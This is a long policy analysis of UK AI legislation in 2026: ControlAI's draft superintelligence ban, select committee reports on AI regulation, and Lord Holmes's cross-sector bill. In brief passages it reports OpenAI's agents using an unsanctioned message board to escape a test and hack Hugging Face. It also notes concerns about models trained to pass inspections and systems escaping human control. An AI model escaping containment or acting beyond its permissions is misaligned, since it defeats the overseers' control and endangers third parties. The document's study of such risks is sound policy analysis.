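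The four skills count only if a system can use them independently, meaning without meaningful human direction. A system still acts independently if a person only supplies money or carries out its instructions. The definition of manipulation covers persuading people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm. ControlAI excluded expressions of opinion and other conduct that human rights law protects, presumably so that ministers could not use the clause against political persuasion.

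The home secretary would choose which suppliers of computing power to regulate, starting with those that have a large share of the national supply. Those suppliers would record each customer, the amount supplied and, as far as they knew, what it was for. Every supplier, regulated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law.

Giving these powers to the home secretary would move AI policy into a department that deals with crime and security. In LabourList nine months earlier, Sobel had proposed AISI as the regulator. The draft does not name AISI, but the home secretary could delegate enforcement to another public authority.

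### Intent, recklessness and prison

Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally work to develop superintelligence or to recklessly disregard the risk of developing it. Helping someone else to develop it is also an offence. Clause 9 prohibits deploying or operating such a system.

Few companies would admit to building a machine able to overpower the state, so ControlAI extended the intentional offence to two kinds of work that a prosecutor could identify more easily. These are work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a dangerous skill, and automated AI research. The prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted superintelligence.

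To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to show that there was a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence, and that the developer ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. The court would presume the substantial risk if the work had materially improved a dangerous skill. If the developer had also broken the official precautions in a relevant way, that would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

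A company charged with the intentional offence could not cite benefits, a voluntary safety code or another research purpose as a defence. In a recklessness case, the court could consider extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but would ignore measures meant to contain a superintelligent system once built. This follows from Sobel's view that nobody would be able to contain one. A scientist who thinks containment is possible would find the rule perverse, because the court would give no credit for containment work.

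Individuals could face life imprisonment. Organisations could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same formula as in the Online Safety Act. Employees who took part in a company's offence would also be liable. They would have a defence only if they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what they were doing and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who understood the project could therefore be guilty, though the court would have to consider seniority when sentencing.

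### A laboratory whose AI agents set the agenda

Suppose a company with a laboratory in London and a worldwide turnover of £10 billion lets AI agents decide how to improve its next model. The agents choose the questions and design and run the experiments. Managers read the results afterwards. If the Act were in force and the home secretary had listed automated AI research, as clause 6 requires, the law would apply as follows.

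1. Under clause 6, choosing research questions and designing experiments count as automated AI research. The agents have "material autonomy" because they set the agenda and nobody approved it before each main stage.
2. Under clause 14, the company commits an offence by intentionally doing this work, even if the agents make no progress towards superintelligence.
3. Under clause 7, the work also counts as helping to develop superintelligence, so prosecutors could charge the company with the main offence.
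4. Under clause 38, the law applies because the company carries out a substantial part of the work in the UK. Moving the computers abroad might not help if the staff in London still organised the research.

For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine is ten per cent of turnover, or £1 billion. The £18 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below £180 million.

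If the company carried on, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. With annual turnover of £10 billion, that would be up to about £1.37 million a day, or £137 million over a hundred days. The draft also treats each day of a continuing offence as a new offence, so a prosecutor might ask for £1 billion a day. A court would probably refuse, because the separate daily fine would then have little purpose.

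The company could avoid all this by having an employee approve the agents' plans before each main stage. ControlAI's definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but ControlAI did not repeat those words for automated research. A manager who approved hundreds of plans without reading them might therefore keep the company within the law. Stricter wording would prevent this, though courts would then have to judge how well a manager had understood each plan.

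### Whether better hacking would make ordinary development a crime

AI companies try to make each new general-purpose model better at programming. A model that writes and understands code well is often better at finding weaknesses in other people's software, whether or not its developer wanted that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, reached Google's alert threshold for hacking.

The intentional offence would probably not cover such a model, because its developer had not designed the work to improve hacking. A security company that trained a model to break into systems, so that customers could repair them, would be at greater risk of committing it. Its customers would authorise the break-ins, but the model would learn skills that also work without permission. ControlAI included no exemption for defensive research, and the ban also applies to government bodies.

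Recklessness is the greater legal danger for an ordinary developer, because the presumption of a substantial risk depends on results. If a new programming model proved materially better at hacking on its own, the court would presume that the work could have led to superintelligence. ControlAI did not say whether the developer could rebut this presumption with evidence. The prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently, and a company that had followed the official precautions could make a good case that it had acted reasonably.

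Much would therefore depend on the precautions, which the home secretary would write. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour during training. They would also have to identify and manage abilities, probably including programming, that are harmless in themselves but likely to improve a dangerous skill. Clause 13 would affect ordinary frontier development even if nobody had committed the main offence. The home secretary would have to keep the burden proportionate to the risk and explain to Parliament why the rules went no further than necessary, but a cautious minister could still make it very hard to release a better programming model.

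Under clause 13, an improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill, which is a low bar for companies that try to improve their models every few months. That definition applies only to clause 13. ControlAI also used "material improvement" in the offences that carry life imprisonment, but did not define it there.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with the American bill, arguing that, by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. This objection is weaker against ControlAI's definition of superintelligence, because current systems are not known to be able to overpower the British state, but stronger against the rules on dangerous skills, which would apply long before a system could do so. Supporters would reply that the rules are meant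 to apply early, because a law that took effect only once a machine could defeat the authorities would be useless. But they could not also claim that the ban would not affect today's general-purpose models.

Sobel had argued in LabourList that a law targeting the most powerful systems "could let specialised and tool-like AI development thrive". The draft fits that aim for a model that reads medical scans, but less well for the general-purpose assistants most people use or for specialised tools that look for security flaws.

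### Inspections and emergency directions

The home secretary could send inspectors to a laboratory or data centre to examine records, question staff and test AI systems. The inspectors could stop the company from watching the tests or keeping a detailed record of them. This would prevent a developer from training its next model to pass, but would also make it harder for the developer to dispute the result.

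If a company seemed likely to break the law and its work might contribute to superintelligence, the home secretary could order it to suspend that work. The draft sets no maximum length for such a suspension. A separate power to preserve evidence would stop the company from deleting data.

The home secretary could issue an emergency direction even if no one had broken the law. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that a dangerous skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could stop a project or restrict the use of computers for up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. It could also apply to an unreleased model. This power is broader than the one in NC12, under which ministers could have acted only after a compromise of important computer networks.

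ControlAI gave companies no special right of appeal against any of these orders. The companies could ask a court to review whether the home secretary had acted lawfully, but judges usually give ministers a lot of leeway on national security.

Within six months of the Act's passing, ministers would also have to set up a scheme to reduce the risk of prosecution for developers who report accidents, and another to protect whistleblowers. But the offences would take effect after three months, so for up to three months a company might have to report an accident without knowing whether doing so could lead to prosecution.

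### Faulty references in the draft

Several clauses refer to the wrong part of the draft.

| Clause | What it refers to | What ControlAI probably meant |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3), on autonomous research | Itself | 6(2), which defines automated AI research |
| 6(5), on adding accelerants | Itself | 6(4), which contains the power to add them |
| 18 and 25, on penalties and inspections | 14(1), which does not exist | 14, the ban on accelerants |
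| 20, on fines for ignoring precautions | 13(7), on ministers' reviews of their own assessment | 13(9), which creates the offence |
| 34, on emergency plans | 36, for the meaning of "reporting period" | 35(8), which defines it |

Both mistakes in clause 6 come from one formatting error. The duty to list automated AI research appears as paragraph (c) of the first subsection, but it should have been its own subsection. Every later subsection is therefore numbered one too low, and the references no longer match.

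Some of these errors could have real effects. The mistake in clause 6(5) might let ministers add new accelerants under the weaker default procedure, in which regulations stand unless Parliament objects. ControlAI evidently meant both Houses to approve such regulations first. Clause 20 attaches the fine for ignoring precautions to a subsection that creates no offence. Another passage would give whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", but the bans on superintelligence and automated research are in other parts of the draft, so the immunity, read literally, would not cover the most serious offences.

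British courts can correct obvious drafting mistakes, as the House of Lords confirmed in Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution (2000), but they are more reluctant when a correction would expose someone to punishment. If ministers adopted the bill, government lawyers could fix these mistakes quickly. Adding the missing definition of "material" would take longer, because someone would have to decide how much a model's hacking ability may improve before its developer risks prison.

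### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

Under clause 32, the home secretary would have to seek an international agreement to ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors. The agreement should include inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. Ministers would also have to hold or co-host an international meeting in each half of the year, and work with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

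ControlAI's bill would require the government to seek an agreement, but not to obtain one. The government used the same verb in the 2024 King's Speech, when it promised to "seek to establish" legislation on AI, and no bill followed. ControlAI added some checks that the speech lacked. The government would have to publish its negotiating objectives in its first annual report and describe its efforts every year. It would also have to plan for superintelligence appearing anywhere in the world and practise those plans every six months.

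The British ban would not apply to work done wholly abroad. It would heavily affect Google DeepMind in London, but Google could move the research to the United States. Britain would then have less expertise and less influence over the company, and the rest of the world would be no safer. Supporters can answer that a government that permits superintelligence at home is in a poor position to ask others to prohibit it.

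*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems would escape human control. Pinsent Masons judged the American bill unlikely to succeed, because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development and Republicans control Congress. A treaty without the United States would leave out the country where most leading Western developers are based.

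### Whether a ban would keep Labour's promise

In his LabourList article, Sobel had presented a ban as a way to keep Labour's manifesto promise. In The House in July 2026, he argued for a ban on national security grounds instead and did not mention the manifesto. But he recalled supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, so he evidently still connected a ban with such regulation.

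There is a good case that the bill would keep Labour's promise to place binding regulation on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Labour did not say what the rules would be, and a ban is a kind of regulation. Parliament regulates chemical weapons and human cloning by banning them. Only a few companies could plausibly build superintelligence, so the heaviest duties would fall on the companies Labour had in mind. The draft also contains much ordinary regulation, including safety precautions, inspections and tests of AI systems by government experts. A minister who enacted only those parts could reasonably claim to have kept the promise.

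On the other hand, Labour made the promise in a chapter on economic growth, alongside support for the AI industry, and promised to make AI models safe, which implies that companies would go on building them. Before the election Peter Kyle had described a legal duty to share test results, a much milder measure than life imprisonment. The draft would not require companies to publish those results or to have outsiders test every model before release. Nor would it deal with fraud, bias or harm to users' mental health from the models people already use. So a government could pass the bill without regulating much of what voters might have expected it to cover.

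The bill as a whole is harder to defend as a manifesto commitment because it goes further than the manifesto did, though part of it would serve the same purpose. If ministers adopted the bill, opponents in the Lords could argue that the public had never voted for a ban, and that the convention protecting manifesto bills did not apply.

### The letter of 11 September

ControlAI published the letter, which Robert Booth first reported in The Guardian. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. They wanted him to build "a coalition of the willing".

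The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, who once ran the civil service. Labour's John McDonnell, the Conservative Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin signed, as did Liberal Democrats and Scottish nationalists.

The letter's signatories are a better measure of support for a ban than ControlAI's longer list, because everyone who signed the letter endorsed a specific bill. Their number is considerable for a proposal to imprison AI developers for life. Some may have supported the principle without studying the clauses, as often happens with backbench bills. Former ministers risked little by signing, since they no longer had a government job to lose.

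The two requests do not depend on each other, and the letter left Burnham room to seek a treaty while refusing to pass a ban at home. He moved slightly towards a treaty on 30 November, when he called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI. Such an agreement would not necessarily ban anything, since a company could promise to keep its superintelligent system under control and go on building it.

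### The government's refusal

The government rejected the bill before Sobel presented it. Figueiredo (2026) reported on 8 September in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Stan reported four days after the letter's publication that the government still did not support the bill.

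"Not the right approach" could mean that ministers object to any ban on superintelligence, to Britain acting alone or to the broad rules on dangerous skills, and campaigners would need a different answer to each. In October the government proposed a narrower measure, using its cyber security bill to create powers to inspect and test AI companies' products. These powers overlap with the inspections in ControlAI's draft but don't prohibit anything. That month Breese said the government was struggling to agree how far its AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

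### The second reading on 13 November

After Sobel's speech, the bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. MPs have about five hours for these bills on a Friday, which is usually enough for only the first few, so Sobel's had almost no chance of a debate. A bill that MPs do not reach can still pass this stage, but only if nobody objects when the clerk reads out its title.

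An MP whose bill is blocked can choose another Friday. UK Parliament listed fifteen of the other bills from the November list again for 4 December, but not Sobel's. He could pick a later date, though his bill would again have to wait behind higher-priority bills unless ministers gave it time.

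## Select committees call for an AI bill

Two parliamentary committees, both chaired by Labour MPs, called for new AI laws in the autumn of 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed rules for everyone who builds or uses AI, and one new regulator to enforce them. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused its call on frontier models, which Labour had promised to regulate. The chair of a third committee had been asking since early 2025 what had happened to the promised bill.

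### Chi Onwurah's questions about the missing bill

Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Before the 2024 election, the committee, under an earlier chair, urged the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would bring in a law within a year, and Onwurah understood that the law was coming soon.

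By March 2025 she was no longer sure. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) relayed her warning in The Guardian that ministers might be putting the bill aside to please Washington. Her committee had asked Lord Vallance whether the delay was a response to attacks on European regulation by US Vice President JD Vance and by Elon Musk.

The evidence for this was circumstantial. Anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian in February that ministers were delaying the bill until at least the summer for the Trump administration's sake. That month the government also renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and, like the United States, refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. In response to Onwurah's warning, DSIT said it still intended to legislate and was refining its proposals. The reply, as Jackson quoted it, did not mention the United States.

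Onwurah returned to the subject on 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to escape a test and hack Hugging Face. According to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, what companies had to report after such an incident and how confident he was in their testing. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". Either answer would have been awkward for him, because sufficient voluntary commitments would make the promised bill unnecessary, and insufficient ones would leave ministers having to explain why they had not introduced it.

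In the same letter, she objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it. It is unclear whether Narayan replied by then.

### The minister's case against a general law

Narayan had set out the government's position at length on 25 February 2026, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that governments regulate better when they start from a particular harm. Equality and data protection law already apply to a company's decisions, whether it makes them with AI or a simple statistical formula.

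His main example was chatbots. Ministers had found that the Online Safety Act might not cover some of them, so they were seeking a power in another bill to bring those chatbots under the Act. A correction like this avoids the problem of defining AI, and ministers can attach it to a bill already before Parliament.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked why powerful AI systems did not need a regulator's approval before release, as medicines do. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet. AISI would examine models before release and help developers reduce the risks, and regulators would enforce the law afterwards. This answer does not cover what happens if AISI finds a dangerous model and the developer releases it anyway.

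Regulators gave Narayan's case some support. According to Computer Weekly, they told the committee they were short of money and staff rather than legal powers. If so, a new law without a larger budget would achieve little. But Ofcom and the privacy and equality regulators confirmed that they could not approve or refuse a new AI product.

A more serious weakness is that correcting the law one harm at a time works only if somebody is looking for the harms. Onwurah, who attended as a guest, asked whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that he had not seen a single study of the gaps across AI as a whole. He could speak for the laws his own department oversaw, but he did not know whether anyone outside it was looking for harms, and he offered to write to her about other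 regulators.

Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative, cited an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud, which produced discriminatory results. He said the government noticed only because charities and campaigners challenged it. Narayan could not remember whether the system used AI. If it did not, a law limited to AI would not have helped, which supports Narayan's preference for laws that apply to any technology.

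On frontier models, Onwurah pointed out that AISI's testers had broken through the safeguards of every system they tried, and asked whether ministers would put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan answered that its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to reform it, though he would keep the question under review. He also welcomed a change in the international debate, saying that the 2023 Bletchley summit had been an "insular, elite conversation" about very long-term risk, whereas governments at the recent summit in India had discussed harms people were already experiencing.

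In most of his evidence, he argued against a single law covering every use of AI. Labour had promised a narrower law for a handful of developers, and nobody at the hearing asked him about it. Only his defence of AISI's voluntary access counts against that narrower bill.

### The human rights committee's regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which questioned Narayan, has six members from each House. It began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral hearings. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee called the existing law "patchy and confused".

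Its main complaint was that the law places responsibility on the wrong people. The committee heard, for example, about AI systems that pick out workers for disciplinary action without good reason. An employer who buys such a system must answer for the result, although the developer designed the system and knows far more about how it works. Large developers can also use their stronger position to pass liability on to their customers. The worker may never learn that AI was involved, which makes the decision harder to challenge.

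The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes that everyone in the supply chain, from the designer of a model to the organisation that uses it, should have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights. Their duties would depend on their role and on how serious the danger was. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and low-risk ones would face fewer requirements.

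The committee suggested making some uses of AI illegal, such as subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, and wanted a public consultation on the details. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions.

One independent body, created by law, would watch for harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. It would also be the central place to raise a concern, so a worker would not first have to find out whether the problem belonged to the privacy regulator or the equality regulator. But the existing regulators know their fields, and a new body covering policing, hiring and prisons would need to learn the same things or rely on them. The government would also have to pay for it, when existing regulators say they are short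 of money.

The committee also wanted stronger protection against automated decisions and warned that merely having a "human in the loop" is not enough. ControlAI's draft bill leaves this loophole open for automated research.

### The business committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, worked much faster. On 22 September 2026 it invited four AI companies to give evidence. The questions it published in advance included whether the law should require safety tests before release, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). On 13 October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why safety concerns had made them leave. MPs put this evidence to representatives of the four companies straight afterwards, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee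 opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

Four weeks later the committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, which it published on 18 November. It did not start from nothing, because it had questioned Narayan and two other ministers in July for an earlier inquiry, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). In the new report the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's rules:

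1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No law entitles the authorities to examine a company's model.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what companies say about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on how companies train models, contain them and use them internally before release.
5. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model.
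6. They do not have to report serious incidents.
7. The authorities lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold someone liable and obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

The fourth gap is easy to overlook because most testing proposals focus on a model's release. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, when a law that applied only once the public could use a model would have placed no duty on OpenAI.

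The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can switch off a model it offers only through its own website, but a developer cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models. A British order to stop one would come too late to affect existing copies, so safeguards would have to apply before release. At that point, the developer is usually outside British jurisdiction.

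To close the gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety Bill and a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to pause or ban models. Separating the two bodies partly answers Narayan's defence of voluntary access, since companies may be more open with an institute that cannot punish them. But the separation would be hard to maintain, because the regulator would need AISI's findings to decide whether a model was too dangerous, and companies would soon realise that the regulator was getting them.

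The committee also thought that ministers, advised by researchers, should decide what level of danger is unacceptable and answer to Parliament for that decision. Without such a threshold, a regulator with the power to ban a model would have no clear basis for doing so.

The committee argued that safety rules would help the economy, because people and businesses will not adopt AI they distrust. It cited an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Opponents of regulation can point to a Microsoft report, cited in Jackson's article on the delayed bill, which estimated that taking five more years to roll out AI could cost over £150 billion. Neither estimate measures the effect of a frontier safety law. The committee's argument would be stronger with evidence that people distrust AI because of frontier risks rather than the everyday harms the human rights committee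 described.

### How the two proposals compare with Labour's promise

| | Labour's 2024 promise | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | The few companies developing the most powerful models | Everyone who designs, changes or uses AI, according to risk | Mainly frontier developers |
| Which harms | Not specified, beyond making models safe | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of redress | Loss of control, cyberattacks, misuse and other harms |
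| Who would enforce the rules | Not specified | One new AI regulator | A new regulator separate from AISI |
| Powers | "Binding", with no details | Approve or forbid high-risk systems, set codes, punish breaches | Pause or ban models |

The business committee's bill is much closer to the manifesto, and ministers could present it as a detailed version of the bill they had promised. The committee also went further than Labour had. It thought that a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights and new offences for misusing models might all be necessary.

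The two committees' proposals would suit different cases. The human rights committee's would protect the worker whom an AI system wrongly picks out for discipline, but they might not cover an agent that hacks a company during a test, because that is mainly a security problem. The business committee's proposals on containment and incident reports fit the hack well but would do less for the worker, whose employer may be using a small, specialised system that is far from the frontier.

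Some rights campaigners already considered Labour's narrow promise inadequate. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told the human rights committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the law to be so narrow that it would do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT. Its effect would depend on how ministers defined the most powerful models. If they set the threshold above every model already in use, the law could be in place for some time before it required anything of AI companies.

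### What a committee can do that a campaign cannot

A select committee can require people to submit documents and can question witnesses in public, powers set out in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report. ControlAI had to email parliamentarians and hope for a meeting. PauseAI UK and journalists took five months to find out that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after its release. Byrne's committee questioned Google DeepMind and AISI on the same day. These powers are weaker against people abroad. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly refused to appear before a Commons committee.

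Unlike peers at question time, committee members can also keep questioning a witness. Onwurah questioned Narayan about the missing analysis until he admitted he had not seen any. Campaigners can quote that admission, but they would have had little chance of getting it themselves.

Select committees' recommendations are not binding, but they are harder to dismiss as the work of a lobby than a campaign's demands. A campaign starts with its conclusion and looks for people who agree, whereas committee members are supposed to hear the opposing evidence first and have to agree a text with members of other parties. The weight of their recommendations has little to do with how many MPs support them. The two committees have eleven Labour MPs between them, fewer than half as many as had signed ControlAI's statement.

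### Alex Sobel's two roles

The human rights committee was less clearly separate from the campaign in September 2026, because its chair, Alex Sobel, was also sponsoring ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence. He introduced the bill on 8 September, and the committee approved its report the next day. ControlAI published its letter to the prime minister on 11 September, and the committee's report came out on 14 September. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member of the committee, had also signed ControlAI's statement.

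Committee chairs are still backbenchers and may introduce bills. But a minister who disliked the committee's report could call it part of Sobel's campaign, and a newspaper could easily leave readers thinking that the committee supported a ban on superintelligence. The bans the committee suggested concern manipulation, profiling and biometric data.

There is little sign that Sobel steered the inquiry towards his own bill. Lord Alton of Liverpool, a peer who belongs to no party, chaired the inquiry's last hearing, at which Narayan appeared, and the record does not list Sobel as present. Half of the committee's members are not Labour. In his comments on the report, Sobel spoke of AI's benefits and asked for proportionate rules aimed at the greatest risks, a much milder position than life imprisonment for developers.

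The overlap may have made him less effective as a campaigner. Within a week he had put his name to two very different AI bills, and the government had rejected the first, as Stan reported. Ministers could now study the milder proposal for months without saying anything more about superintelligence.

### The replies that were due

The government had two months, until 14 November 2026, to answer the human rights committee. It had not done so by 17 November, when rights groups complained to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Under the same two-month convention, the government's reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due around 18 January 2027.

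Byrne got a first reaction on 30 November, when he questioned Burnham at the Liaison Committee as a committee chair. He published the exchange the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). By his account, the prime minister proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Byrne told him that they echoed the committee's report.

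The second and third principles match gaps the committee listed. But Burnham credited the principles to advice from AISI and conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and the committee may have reached similar conclusions from the same experts. He also presented the principles as the start of a discussion about "global guardrails" under Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, not as the contents of a British bill.

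The government came closest to meeting one of the recommendations before the report came out, with the October clause on inspections that Smith described. That clause would partly close the gap on access to models. But within a week of Burnham's appearance, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent checks.

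## The campaign for a wider AI law

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to regulate AI across the economy in November 2023, before Labour made its promise. Rights groups first focused on police use of AI, but by November 2026 they too were asking for a law that covered everyone who builds or uses the technology. They were concerned about people such as benefit claimants and job applicants, who might gain little from a law that covered only a few frontier developers.

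### Lord Holmes's two attempts

Holmes won a place for his bill in the Lords ballot. The week before he introduced it, Rishi Sunak's government had put AI regulation "very firmly on the back burner", according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. Peers debated the bill in March 2024 and it completed its Lords stages on 10 May, but it never reached the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. On 22 May Sunak called the general election, and the bill fell when that Parliament ended.

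Labour was friendly to the idea in opposition. Lord Leong told the Lords on 10 May that there was "consensus about the need for some kind of AI regulation", though not about its form, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). By January 2026, when he was a government whip, he was much more doubtful about a single AI bill.

Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025, after Labour had come to power. Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK?* points out that the text had not changed. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, a formality, before the session ended in 2026.

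### What the bill would require

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require ministers to set up an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators rather than replace them. The Authority would look for gaps between the regulators' responsibilities, review laws on subjects such as product safety and privacy, watch for new risks and accredit independent auditors. It would have to take account of principles including safety, fairness and people's ability to challenge a decision.

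Ministers would also have to make regulations with these requirements:

1. Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI must have an AI officer, who is responsible for its safe and unbiased use.
2. Anyone who trains AI must give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent.
3. Anyone who supplies a product or service involving AI must label it, warn customers and let them give or refuse consent in advance.
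4. Businesses must allow accredited auditors to examine their AI systems.

The Authority would work with regulators on "sandboxes", small supervised trials in which companies test new products on real customers. It would also have to run a long-term programme of public engagement.

Holmes told the Lords that the AI officer was a role rather than a person, according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), so a small firm could presumably give the job to someone it already employed. But his bill had no exemption for small firms, so even a shop that used a chatbot to answer customers would need an AI officer. Under the bill's principles, burdens should be in proportion to the risk, but only the Authority would have to take account of those principles, and ministers would write the regulations.

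Much else would depend on those regulations. They could create offences and fines, though the bill does not specify any. On copyright, ministers could decide that a writer or musician who had not opted out had consented, the arrangement many in the creative industries were fighting. Ministers could also change the Authority's functions or abolish it if both Houses agreed.

The bill's duties to appoint an officer and admit auditors apply to "any business", which probably leaves out government departments, councils and police forces. The bill would therefore give less protection to someone wrongly flagged for benefit fraud by a department's algorithm than to someone rejected for a job by a company's software. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had a separate bill covering public bodies. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* would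 require them to assess the impact of their automated systems and meet transparency standards.

### Why Holmes wanted one law for every sector

In *AI Regulation Report*, Holmes (2025) built his case around eight people: a voter, a scam victim, a benefit claimant, a job seeker, a teenager, a creative worker, a transplant patient and a teacher. No single regulator looks after all of them. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, a one-page summary dated 3 February 2026, he added that some fields have no competent regulator. Where a regulator exists, he wrote, it may know little about AI, and the principles it is supposed to follow are voluntary.

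Holmes also used ministers' own statements against them. They had indicated that they might need targeted laws on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and an "AI growth lab" for trying out new products. In Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, he complained that the government planned neither a general AI law nor specific ones, although it admitted that legislation was needed. This was slightly unfair, since ministers were by then seeking a power over chatbots in another bill.

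Holmes had some support from business. At the launch of his summary, Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, which represents company leaders, described good governance as the way boards give companies direction. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that a government that waits ends up reacting to one problem after another.

### The Lords debate of 4 June 2026

Three weeks after a King's Speech that contained no AI bill, Holmes asked ministers what they thought of the case for a cross-sector law. Seventeen peers, including Holmes, spoke in less than an hour before the minister did, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Holmes said young people were being rejected for jobs without knowing that AI had ruled them out, and would have little redress if they did know. He answered those who feared that regulation would hold back innovation by saying that telecoms rules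 had helped to build a British industry.

The Conservatives were divided. Lord Harper, a former cabinet minister, wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles, and opposed a single AI regulator. Lord Markham, speaking for the front bench, thought that one regulator could not cover business, health, education and defence. Neither objection is strong against Holmes's bill, because his AI Authority would leave those fields to the regulators that already oversee them. Harper's short law is close to one part of Holmes's bill.

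Lord Young of Acton, also a Conservative, objected to the whole idea. He expected large companies to cope easily with new rules but start-ups to suffer. He also argued that AI companies already have a commercial reason to be careful, citing Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, drew the opposite conclusion from Mythos because, although Anthropic had chosen not to release it to the public, a company more interested in profit might choose differently.

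Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher and former Lord Chief Justice, argued for one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary. He said that the problems AI causes for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and automated decisions, also arise in other professions. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, argued that the military use of AI needs rules of its own. She described an American strike on a school in Iran that had killed more than 150 people, and blamed it on a targeting system so fast that nobody could check its database.

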